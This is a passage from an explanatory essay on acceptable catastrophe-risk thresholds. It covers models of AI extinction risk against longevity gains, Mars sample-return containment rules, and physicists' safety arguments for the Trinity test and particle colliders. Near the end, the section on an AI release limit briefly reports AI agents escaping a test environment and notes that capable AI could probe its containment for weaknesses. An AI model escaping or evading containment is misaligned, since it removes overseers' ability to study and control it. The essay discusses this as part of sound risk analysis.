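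The answer also depends on what medicine could achieve without superintelligence. If it could extend the average life to 700 years, the break-even probability would be 50%, and if it could reach 1,400 years, it would be zero. Roman Yampolskiy's proposal to ban superintelligence but keep narrow tools that cure diseases would therefore sacrifice far fewer years of life than Bostrom's simple model implies, if the tools worked. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years, but doesn't estimate how likely one is.

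Bostrom adds other considerations one at a time. One is discounting, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so discounting reduces the possible gain far more than what is at risk. Another is diminishing returns: few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long, which suggests that they value the years they already expect more than extra ones. The table gives the break-even probability for launching now or never. The discounted figures follow from Bostrom's formulas.

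| Assumptions | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% |
| 60 years instead of 40 | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | 72% |
| The same, with diminishing returns as well | Between 50% and 80% |

All these figures are far above any threshold that campaigners have proposed, but they count only people alive today. Bostrom calls this a "person-affecting" perspective and leaves future generations for later work. He argued in 2003 that if future people count too, reducing existential risk could justify even a very long delay in developing technology. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

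### Would you kill 97% of people to save the rest?

One reader objected that the simple model gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. A footnote in the paper confirms this by allowing the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose someone could give 3% of humanity 1,400 years each by killing everybody else. That averages 42 years per person across the original population, which is more than 40, so the killing counts as an improvement under the model.

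The reader then argued that the gamble is even worse than the massacre for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble would probably leave nobody. A person who finds the massacre monstrous should therefore reject the gamble too.

Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. But the reader's comparison also applies to those later models. In some of them, the best choice is to launch at a risk of about 20%, which by the same reasoning is like killing 1.6 billion people so that the others can live longer.

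Bostrom also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing technological progress to continue. That difference may help justify a government's decision not to ban AI, but it does less to justify a company launching a system it believes has a 20% chance of killing everyone. His remaining point was that a massacre leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, an inequality many people object to. This is a reason to prefer a danger that everyone shares, but it seems a weak one when that danger is human extinction.

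### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström was dismayed by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls its restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and, if anyone objects, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström finds this especially odd from a philosopher known for stressing the value of the far future.

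Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and denies that his models imply any particular policy. He told other critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but thought it useful to study one consideration at a time. He also pointed out that governments spend little on distant generations. Still, he sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which sounds like advice, so Häggström has reason to worry that policymakers will take it that way.

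Häggström's other main objection is that the models measure how long and how well people live, but mostly leave out what they want. Bostrom does consider people's concern for living relatives. A grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, and they might want to hurry for her sake, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. But many people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died, and no opposing wish offsets that one.

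Häggström suspects that ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He offers no survey to support this. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

### Jones on growth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs higher living standards against the risk of extinction. He assumes that AI would raise consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of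 consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, and they should shut it down at once.

How long they should use it depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if extra wealth loses its value faster, people soon value their lives too much to risk them for more wealth. With a risk aversion of 2 on the standard scale, where logarithmic utility is 1, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

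In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table lists the highest extinction risk worth taking under three assumptions about AI's benefits.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
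| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth could justify a risk of only 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling at a risk aversion of 2. If well-being is 6 today, no amount of money can raise it above 7. That gain would justify a one-in-seven risk if living standards otherwise stayed the same, but ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the justifiable risk.

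Longer lives justify a much larger risk because extra years don't lose value the way extra income does. In Jones's model, an AI that halved the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people with a risk aversion of 2 should accept a 29% chance of extinction in exchange. Most of the case for taking large risks therefore rests on medical advances rather than higher incomes, as it does in Bostrom's model.

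Jones's model can also produce a limit of zero. If AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives, the highest acceptable risk falls as they give more weight to the future. It reaches zero when they stop discounting the future altogether, because they would be risking an endless future for a finite gain. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight increases the highest risk people would accept, because every later generation would live longer too. In one such calculation, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Whether caring about future people leads to zero tolerance therefore depends on what one assumes AI would do for them.

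Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. This assumption led to the objection about killing 97% of people. Jones concedes that many people see extinction as worse, and that accounting for their view could lower the acceptable risk.

### Delay costs less than refusal

Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing launching now with never launching, but most campaigners who want a halt would let development resume some day. On his assumptions, the average person would lose 1,360 years of expected life if the launch never happened and about 34 if it were delayed by a year, because one person in 40 would die during that year. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 10% to below about 7.8%.

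Bostrom's own models of when to launch take this into account. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best plan is to wait 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would raise the chance of success from 81% to 83%, which no longer makes up for the 2.5% of people who would die during that year. Adding discounting, a better life after the launch and diminishing returns changes the best wait to between 6.7 and 11.3 years.

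The risk worth accepting depends on how quickly waiting reduces it. If research halved the risk each year, it would be best to wait until the risk was about 3%. If waiting didn't reduce it at all, then in the model without discounting, it would be best to launch immediately even if the risk were 95%.

The model also overstates the deaths caused by a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but about 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or only 0.8% of the population. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but over the next few years a delay would lead to about a third as many deaths as Bostrom assumes. Using today's death rate in his formula lowers the risk at which the wait would end in the example above from 19% to roughly 6%.

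Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. He therefore suggests reaching that point quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before deploying the system widely. This advice assumes that developers can contain the system while they study it.

Models that count more than the lifespans of people alive today can also favour waiting. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until researchers can't lower the risk any further. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to Jones's model, and a 2025 correction showed that pausing is best in some cases. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of a launch against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few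 per cent, and warns that selfish people who want to prolong their own lives would have reason to accept an even higher risk.

A pause that went wrong could do more harm than these sums suggest. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. For example, a pause could drive the work into secret programmes, or let computing power build up until AI advances in a sudden leap. It could also become permanent by accident. He compares people who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who intends to get into the cold water but keeps putting it off.

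Someone who accepts no risk would want the pause to be permanent, since some risk would always remain. A campaigner who would accept a one-in-a-million risk would give up AI's benefits only until researchers could show that a system was that safe, although nobody knows how long that would take.

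## How safe must samples from other worlds be before they reach Earth?

Space agencies already work to a near-zero limit for a danger that could, at worst, threaten life across the planet. A spacecraft that brings rocks back from Mars might also bring living organisms, and if they escaped and multiplied, nobody could remove them. The European Space Agency (ESA) therefore wants no more than a one-in-a-million chance that even one unsterilised Martian particle escapes. The chance of harm is smaller than the chance of escape, but nobody can calculate how much smaller.

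### What could a Martian microbe do?

A poisonous chemical in a sample would affect only a small area, but an organism that can reproduce might spread. According to the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), which ESA commissioned, an organism would have to escape, survive in conditions very unlike those on Mars, multiply, spread, and then cause disease or drive out species that live here. Terrestrial microbes have caused such harm after a small release. In 1952, someone released the myxoma virus on a single estate in France, and within two years it had killed 90% of the country's wild rabbits.

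A Martian plague among humans is less likely than damage to other species. Microbes that infect people have to grow at 37 °C, and Mars seldom gets warmer than 20 °C. Nearly all of them also evolved alongside hosts that Mars doesn't have. The biologist Joshua Lederberg called the question of whether Martian microbes could infect people "a conceptual impasse", because they wouldn't be adapted to live in the human body, but the immune system wouldn't be equipped to fight them either. In 1997, the US National Research Council concluded that Martian organisms were unlikely to do significant harm, but added that the risk "is not zero".

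### The treaty and COSPAR's policy

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 100 countries have joined, requires its members to avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from extraterrestrial matter and to take "appropriate measures" where necessary. It does not specify any probability or list the measures.

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, sets out detailed rules in its planetary protection policy, which it describes as voluntary and not legally binding (COSPAR, 2026). The policy puts every mission that brings material back to Earth in Category V, then divides that category by where the material comes from. Samples from the Moon and Venus qualify for "unrestricted Earth return" because scientists agree that nothing lives there. Samples from Mars always fall under "restricted Earth return".

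For asteroids, comets and icy moons, mission planners answer six questions, such as whether the body has always lacked liquid water and whether radiation has sterilised it. They have to contain the sample only if every answer is "no" or "uncertain", so one good reason to think the material harmless is enough to lift the restriction.

The policy's strictest language is for the restricted category, which has an "absolute prohibition of destructive impact" when the spacecraft returns. Scientists must keep unsterilised material contained and can't distribute it until they have sterilised it or tested it for life and biological hazards. If they think the container may have failed on the way home and can't sterilise the sample, they should abandon it in space.

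Even under an absolute prohibition, someone has to decide how unlikely a crash or a leak must be, because no engineer can promise that a capsule will never crash. COSPAR sets numerical limits for the opposite danger, that a spacecraft will carry microbes from Earth to another world. The usual limit is one in 1,000, and for the icy moons it is one in 10,000. Its rules for restricted samples have no such limit, although it calls protecting the Earth the highest priority in planetary protection for Mars.

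### Where one in a million came from

The one-in-a-million limit comes from a 1999 letter by John Rummel, NASA's planetary protection officer. His draft requirement was that the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle at least 0.2 micrometres (one five-thousandth of a millimetre) across should be below that limit. Microbiologists used filters with pores of about that size to sterilise air and liquids. According to the European Science Foundation, the limit was meant to be a probability that governments and the public already accepted elsewhere, and strict enough to show early on what safety would cost.

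ESA asked the foundation in 2011 to review both numbers. The study group, which included Rummel, had good evidence for changing the size, because biologists had found microbes that could pass through a 0.2-micrometre filter. The group also decided to count viruses, which can be as small as 0.017 micrometres, and gene transfer agents, virus-like particles that carry genes between bacteria and can be as small as 0.03 micrometres. It therefore reduced the limit twentyfold, to 0.01 micrometres. Engineers who couldn't meet that limit at reasonable cost might get permission, after an independent review, to risk releasing a particle of up to 0.05 micrometres. The group considered the release of anything larger unacceptable "under any circumstance".

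The group found no comparable evidence for the probability. It traced the general use of one in a million to a 1973 notice by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was looking for a risk that was "essentially zero" and apparently did not consult many experts. Regulators elsewhere adopted the same figure for very different purposes.

| Rule | What may happen with a chance of one in a million | Period |
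|---|---|---|
| FDA, food from animals exposed to carcinogens | One consumer gets cancer | A lifetime |
| UK Health and Safety Executive, general guidance | One person dies | A year |
| Sterile surgical instruments | A living microbe remains on an item | Each item |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, future reactors | A large release of radioactive material | A year, per reactor |
| ESA, Mars samples | One unsterilised particle escapes | 100 years after leaving Mars |

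The US guideline on surgical instruments calls the figure "strictly arbitrary". Aviation regulators came closer to deriving theirs. They started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of one in ten million per hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic faults, so each could have a chance of at most one in a billion per hour. The hundred was arbitrary, but the rest of the calculation was based on real accidents, and no such record exists for Martian microbes.

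The study group kept one in a million anyway, and a new review reached the same conclusion in 2025. The threshold was a choice, unlike the particle size, which scientists derived from biology. In *2025 ESF MSR study*, a presentation for ESA, Stoll (2026) calls the threshold "a practical convention" and recommends research into whether recent pandemics have changed how much risk people will accept.

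### A release isn't a disaster

The chance of a disaster is the chance that a particle is released multiplied by the chance that a released particle would do serious harm. Suppose the chance of release is one in a million, the chance that the particle carries a living organism is 1%, and the chance that such an organism would cause a catastrophe is one in 1,000. The total risk is then one in 100 billion. If a released particle were certain to cause a catastrophe, the total would be one in a million. The criterion therefore limits the risk even if nobody knows what lives on Mars.

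The study group gives the example of Ulysses, a probe launched in 1990 with plutonium on board. Reviewers estimated that an accidental release would raise the most exposed person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer by 1.5 in a million. The chance of such a release was below one in 100,000, so the overall added risk was about 1.5 in 100 billion. The reviewers could calculate this because doctors know what plutonium does to people. The study group thought the chance of harm from a Martian organism was low, but could base that only on expert opinion.

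That missing factor matters to anyone who wants a strict limit on extinction risk. The physicist Adrian Kent would allow much less than one expected death, so he would consider a one-in-a-million chance of extinction far too high. If the chance of escape is one in a million, the chance that an escaped particle kills everyone must be less than one in 8,000 to bring the extinction risk below one in eight billion, which is one expected death among eight billion people. Kent's stricter limit of 10^-15 per year, added up over the century that ESA's rule covers, requires it to be less than one in ten million. Most biologists would probably accept the first figure and might well accept the second, but they have no experiment to confirm either.

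### Sealing Mars out

Engineers can use the spacecraft's design and tests of its parts to estimate the chance of a release. Suppose a container has a one-in-1,000 chance of sealing badly, and a sensor has a one-in-1,000 chance of missing the leak. If those failures are independent, the chance of an undetected leak is one in a million. But that is the total chance allowed for the whole journey, so the seal or the sensor would have to be more reliable to leave room for risk at other steps. The study group also warns that sensors often fail more easily than the equipment they monitor.

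Even if the samples are well sealed, Martian dust could reach Earth on the outside of the spacecraft. Engineers therefore have to "break the chain of contact", which means that nothing exposed to Mars reaches the Earth or the Moon unless it is sterile or sealed inside something clean. In the plan that the European Science Foundation examined, a small rocket carries the samples into orbit around Mars. Another spacecraft, which has never landed there, catches the container and encloses it for the trip home. Near Earth, the spacecraft releases an entry capsule and steers away from the planet.

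The capsule has to survive the heat of re-entry and a hard landing without breaking open. If it broke up at high altitude, it could scatter particles thinly over a wide area. Micrometeoroids could also puncture the container on the way, so the group wanted sensors to detect a hole. Mission managers would review the flight before it left Earth, before it left Mars and before they committed it to re-entry. Until that last review, they could still keep the samples away from Earth.

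Once the rocks had landed, scientists would treat them like the most dangerous known pathogens, such as Ebola, and open the samples only in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Engineers can calculate the risk less well at this stage than at any other. Judging by past leaks of pathogens, the group thought that once the material was in the laboratory, the most likely cause of a release was human error or a deliberate act. Sterilisation methods are designed for life based on carbon and water, so scientists can't be sure they would kill anything else.

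### Apollo's leaky quarantine

NASA tried to contain possible alien life when it brought people and rocks back from the Moon in 1969. In July 1965, NASA and Public Health Service officials recommended building a receiving laboratory only if NASA took responsibility for keeping astronauts, samples and equipment behind biological barriers, according to the National Academies' *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002). NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston and assured the public that its precautions were exhaustive.

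The Apollo 11 quarantine precautions failed almost from the moment the capsule returned. NASA had planned to lift the capsule out of the Pacific with the crew sealed inside, but it feared that the astronauts might suffocate or drown. So it let air out of the capsule during the descent and had the crew climb out at sea in isolation suits. The suits probably leaked, because the astronauts later found saltwater inside them. In the laboratory, gloves tore and drains overflowed. The plan also allowed doctors to take a seriously ill astronaut to hospital, which would have broken the quarantine in the very case it was meant for.

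Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck* describes research by the historian Dagomar Degroot, who found that lunar material reached 24 workers despite equipment meant to protect them. The workers had to be quarantined, and the failures were "largely hidden from the public". The breaches did no harm because the Moon is lifeless, so the lack of harm is not evidence of how good the containment was. NASA officials had known about many of the faults from inspections and tests, but they also had a deadline for the Moon landing.

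Modern plans for Mars avoid the hardest of these problems by sending robots. If a seal fails, controllers can leave a container of rocks in space, but they almost certainly wouldn't leave a crew there. COSPAR wants a quarantine for anyone who returns from Mars, yet concedes that astronauts working on the surface can't do everything inside closed systems. A robotic mission might keep the chance of even one particle escaping below one in a million, but a crewed mission probably couldn't, because people would have walked through Martian dust.

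### Too risky or already here?

Some critics think no precaution on Earth is good enough. The International Committee Against Mars Sample Return, a small campaign group, has argued that scientists should test the samples for dangerous life before bringing them to Earth. They could do this on Mars, but the instruments that fit on a rover might miss an organism. A space station or a base on the Moon would have better equipment, but COSPAR treats the Earth, the Moon and everything in orbit around them as a single environment, because people travel between them. A laboratory in either place would need the same containment as one on Earth, and its staff would eventually return to Earth.

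If these critics want proof of zero risk, they are in effect asking for the mission never to happen. The European Science Foundation considered Richard Stewart's rule, which forbids an activity until its supporters show "no appreciable risk". Nobody can show that for Martian rocks, so the study group concluded that the rule "would simply lead to the cancellation" of the mission. It instead chose a rule requiring the best available technology, and added the one-in-a-million limit so that engineers would have to invent something better if existing technology could not meet it.

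Cancelling a mission to bring rocks back from Mars wouldn't be absurd. Humanity would lose a chance to learn whether life began twice, but someone who accepts no risk of extinction would give up far less by cancelling the mission than by refusing AI, which might help cure diseases.

Other critics think the rules are a waste of money. The engineer Robert Zubrin, who campaigns for people to settle on Mars, has long argued that Martian rocks land on Earth all the time without causing plagues. Asteroid impacts blast them off Mars, and scientists had studied more than 50 of these meteorites by 2012. If some carried live microbes, life on Earth has been exposed to them for billions of years, and a few hundred more grams of Martian rock would add almost nothing to the existing risk.

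The argument has some official support. One of COSPAR's six questions for asteroids and icy moons is whether equivalent material already reaches Earth naturally, and a "yes" exempts the sample from containment. But samples from Mars don't qualify for this exemption. Organisms that would die in a meteorite might survive the trip in a spacecraft. A meteorite has to survive the shock of the impact that launched it and then, usually, a very long journey through radiation. A spacecraft would bring its samples back within a few years, shielded and undamaged, and they could include soft rock or dust that would never survive as a meteorite.

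The meteorites are therefore good evidence that tough Martian microbes, if they exist, are not deadly to everything on Earth, but weaker evidence about fragile ones. The study group thought natural exchange could have influenced evolution, so it might have done damage long ago that nobody would now recognise.

### Who will bring the first samples home?

NASA's rover Perseverance has been collecting samples since it landed in 2021, but NASA has no approved mission to fetch them. The joint programme with ESA was last estimated to cost about $11 billion and return the samples in 2040. Brown (2026), in *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled*, reports that Congress ended support for the programme in January 2026. Critics had objected to the programme's cost and delays.

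NASA is starting over on its plan to return the Perseverance samples from Mars. In January 2027, a team will begin looking for cheaper ways to retrieve them and will consider whether NASA can remove some of the constraints on the mission, according to *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026). The team's final report is due in the winter of 2027–28, according to *NASA’s New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed* (David, 2026).

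China will probably be the first country to bring samples back from Mars. It plans to launch Tianwen-3 around 2028 and return at least 500 grams of Martian material in 2031. Xinhua's *Chief scientist of China's Tianwen-3 mission says search for signs of life* (2026) reports that officials expect to choose a landing site by the end of 2026 and will build a planetary protection laboratory to isolate the samples. Scientists at the laboratory, in Hefei, will sterilise samples and assess their biological risks. *China Moves Forward on Mars Sample Return Mission* (David, 2026) reports that a Chinese official has promised that the country will follow COSPAR's policy.

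That promise doesn't commit China to the one-in-a-million limit, because the number is in ESA's standard, not in COSPAR's rules for restricted samples. The mission may also collect riskier material. In *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces*, Deng (2026) writes that the spacecraft will drill below the surface to look for traces of ancient life. Stoll reports that reviewers considered the NASA and ESA samples less dangerous than material from deeper underground, where rock shields organisms from radiation. The reviewers still saw no reason to relax the precautions.

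### Could AI have a release limit?

Planetary protection experts limited the probability that a particle from a Mars sample escapes, which would have to happen before the sample could do any harm. They did this without first agreeing on whether Mars has life or how deadly it might be. AI regulators could try something similar. People who disagree wildly about p(doom) might still agree on a maximum probability that an untested model escapes from the computers where its developer is studying it.

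Showing that an AI developer had met the limit would be much harder. An engineer can drop a hundred capsules on concrete and measure how often they crack. But a capable AI system might look for weaknesses in its containment, which a grain of dust can't do. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026, and a more capable model may find a way out that no earlier test revealed. Tests on today's model therefore give a less reliable estimate of the next one's risk.

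Biologists know roughly how small a virus can be, so they can treat particles smaller than 0.01 micrometres as almost certainly harmless. AI also has no comparable threshold, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it could cause extinction. PauseAI's founder and Stop AI both put the limit at GPT-4, but companies have since released far more capable models without causing human extinction.

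Controllers can leave a damaged capsule in space, and only a few governments could send another one to Mars. That small number is why COSPAR's policy works, to the extent that it does. An AI company can delete a dangerous model, but its rivals may be months from building their own, so a release limit would need to cover all of these companies.

The biggest difference is that scientists can learn most of what they want to know about a Martian rock while it stays in a sealed cabinet, whereas AI companies make their money by giving the public access to their models. Containment could reduce the danger during testing, but once a company puts a model on sale, the chance of release is 100%. Safety then depends entirely on how likely the released model is to do harm, and planetary protection experts couldn't calculate the equivalent probability for Martian samples.

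## How did physicists answer fears that an experiment could destroy the Earth?

Physicists mostly answered by arguing that the known laws of nature ruled out such a disaster. For particle colliders, they could also point out that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. Hardly any of them said beforehand how small the chance of disaster would have to be. The best-known exception is a limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb test, but it is doubtful that anyone set it.

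### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Great heat can make atomic nuclei fuse, which releases more heat. If nitrogen nuclei fused fast enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, reported the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, recalled working on the problem and finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" in a 1991 interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

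Emil Konopinski then did fuller calculations at Los Alamos and wrote up a version with Cloyd Marvin and Teller in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy with how fast the hot air would radiate it away. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose one that made a runaway reaction more likely, assuming for example that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough. The air still lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was only a factor of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, but a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, and no bomb then planned came close.

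The three physicists conceded a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that a runaway reaction in the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans now contain.

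### Did Compton set a limit?

The three-in-a-million limit comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 after talking to Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck quoted him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But she also reported that he would have stopped the project only if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Although the quote sounds like zero tolerance, a three-in-a-million limit allowed a risk equivalent to some 7,000 expected deaths, given the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

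Bethe rejected the story, writing in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Adrian Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000 and heard back through an intermediary that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head".

Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, since Konopinski and his co-authors gave no estimate of the risk. But he thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to risk humanity's future. That is weak evidence, as people often leave misquotations alone. Even if Buck quoted him correctly, Compton was describing his limit fourteen years after the test, so we can learn little from it about how anyone made the decision in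 1945.

Later writers have also changed the number. Horgan gives one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure, and a 2025 paper on AI gives three in 100,000, ten times higher than Buck's.

### Cosmic rays and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. After newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the planet, four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, reviewed the danger. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possibilities. A collision might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might shift empty space into a more stable state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might make a "strangelet", a lump of matter containing particles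 called strange quarks, which could convert the nuclei around it into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet.

Physicists dismissed the black hole scenario because gravity in these collisions would be at least 10^22 times too weak to create one. A strangelet would be dangerous only if four unlikely things were true: strange matter is stable in bulk, tiny lumps of it last long enough to do harm, the collider can make them, and they carry a negative charge. A positively charged strangelet would repel other nuclei and remain harmlessly in whatever material it landed in.

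The reviewers also looked for collisions like RHIC's in nature. Some cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, are heavy nuclei that collide with one another. About 10^47 comparable collisions have happened close enough, and long enough ago, for a change in empty space to have reached us by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. If none of the natural collisions caused a disaster, the chance that one of RHIC's would is at most about 2 × 10^11 divided by 10^47, or 2 × 10^-36.

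Physicists assessed the risk from strangelets by looking at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in those rays have struck iron on its surface about 10^28 times, and the Moon hasn't turned into strange matter. But because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, any strangelet it produced would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it could stop. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might move slowly enough to survive.

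Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used cosmic rays that collide head-on in space to estimate the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would make dangerous strangelets. Slow, dangerous strangelets from cosmic-ray collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually destroy those stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. Dar and his co-authors calculated from this that RHIC had less than a one-in-500-million chance per year of destroying the Earth.

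But this argument also has a loophole. A strangelet that decayed after a fraction of a second might never reach a star, yet it could last long enough in a laboratory to start consuming the Earth. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined such loopholes but accepted that they did not weaken the theoretical arguments against strangelets, on which Jaffe and his co-authors mainly relied.

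### Kent's 120 deaths

Kent mainly complained that physicists had presented their upper limits on the risk as reassuring without asking how low a risk to everyone needs to be. He multiplied the limits by the six billion people then alive. The table shows the results for RHIC's planned ten years.

| Evidence against dangerous strangelets | Chance of disaster is at most | Expected deaths are at most |
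|---|---|---|
| The Moon's survival, on the most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| The rate of exploding stars | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| The Moon's survival, on more cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| The Moon's survival, on the most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a cautious person should consider a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone at least as bad. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but reassuring people with the probability alone leaves out how many lives are at risk.

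Dar and his co-authors also wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the yearly risk were as high as their limit allowed, the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth during that time would be 63%.

The first version of the Brookhaven review made a similar mistake when it described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspects that the reviewers asked the wrong question about the Moon. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made some 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly not have survived. But if RHIC had a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, cosmic rays should have made only about one. The Moon would then have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

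The reviewers withdrew the phrase after Kent's criticism, tightened their limits tenfold and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the strength of the first version. Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in 2003.

None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. The figures in the table are upper limits, and the real risk may well have been zero. Kent was criticizing the claim that the survival of the Moon and stars was reassuring enough by itself. He wanted society to agree on a limit for acceptable risk before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to consult experts with no stake in the result.

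### Three arguments for one collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, revived the fear of black holes. Frank Wilczek, one of the four Brookhaven reviewers, had argued that existing accelerators couldn't make them, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. Physicists could no longer assume that black holes would never form, so they needed to show that any that did form would be harmless.

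In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that tiny black holes made in a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. First, several theories predict that these black holes would evaporate at once. Second, any that lasted would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. Third, any that were both stable and neutral would either grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies, or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. Astronomers have observed very old stars of both kinds.

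CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns" about anything the collider might produce. Physicists published no probability of a black hole disaster, though Mangano mentioned a figure below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

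A number like 10^-40 is only as trustworthy as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of a disaster on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

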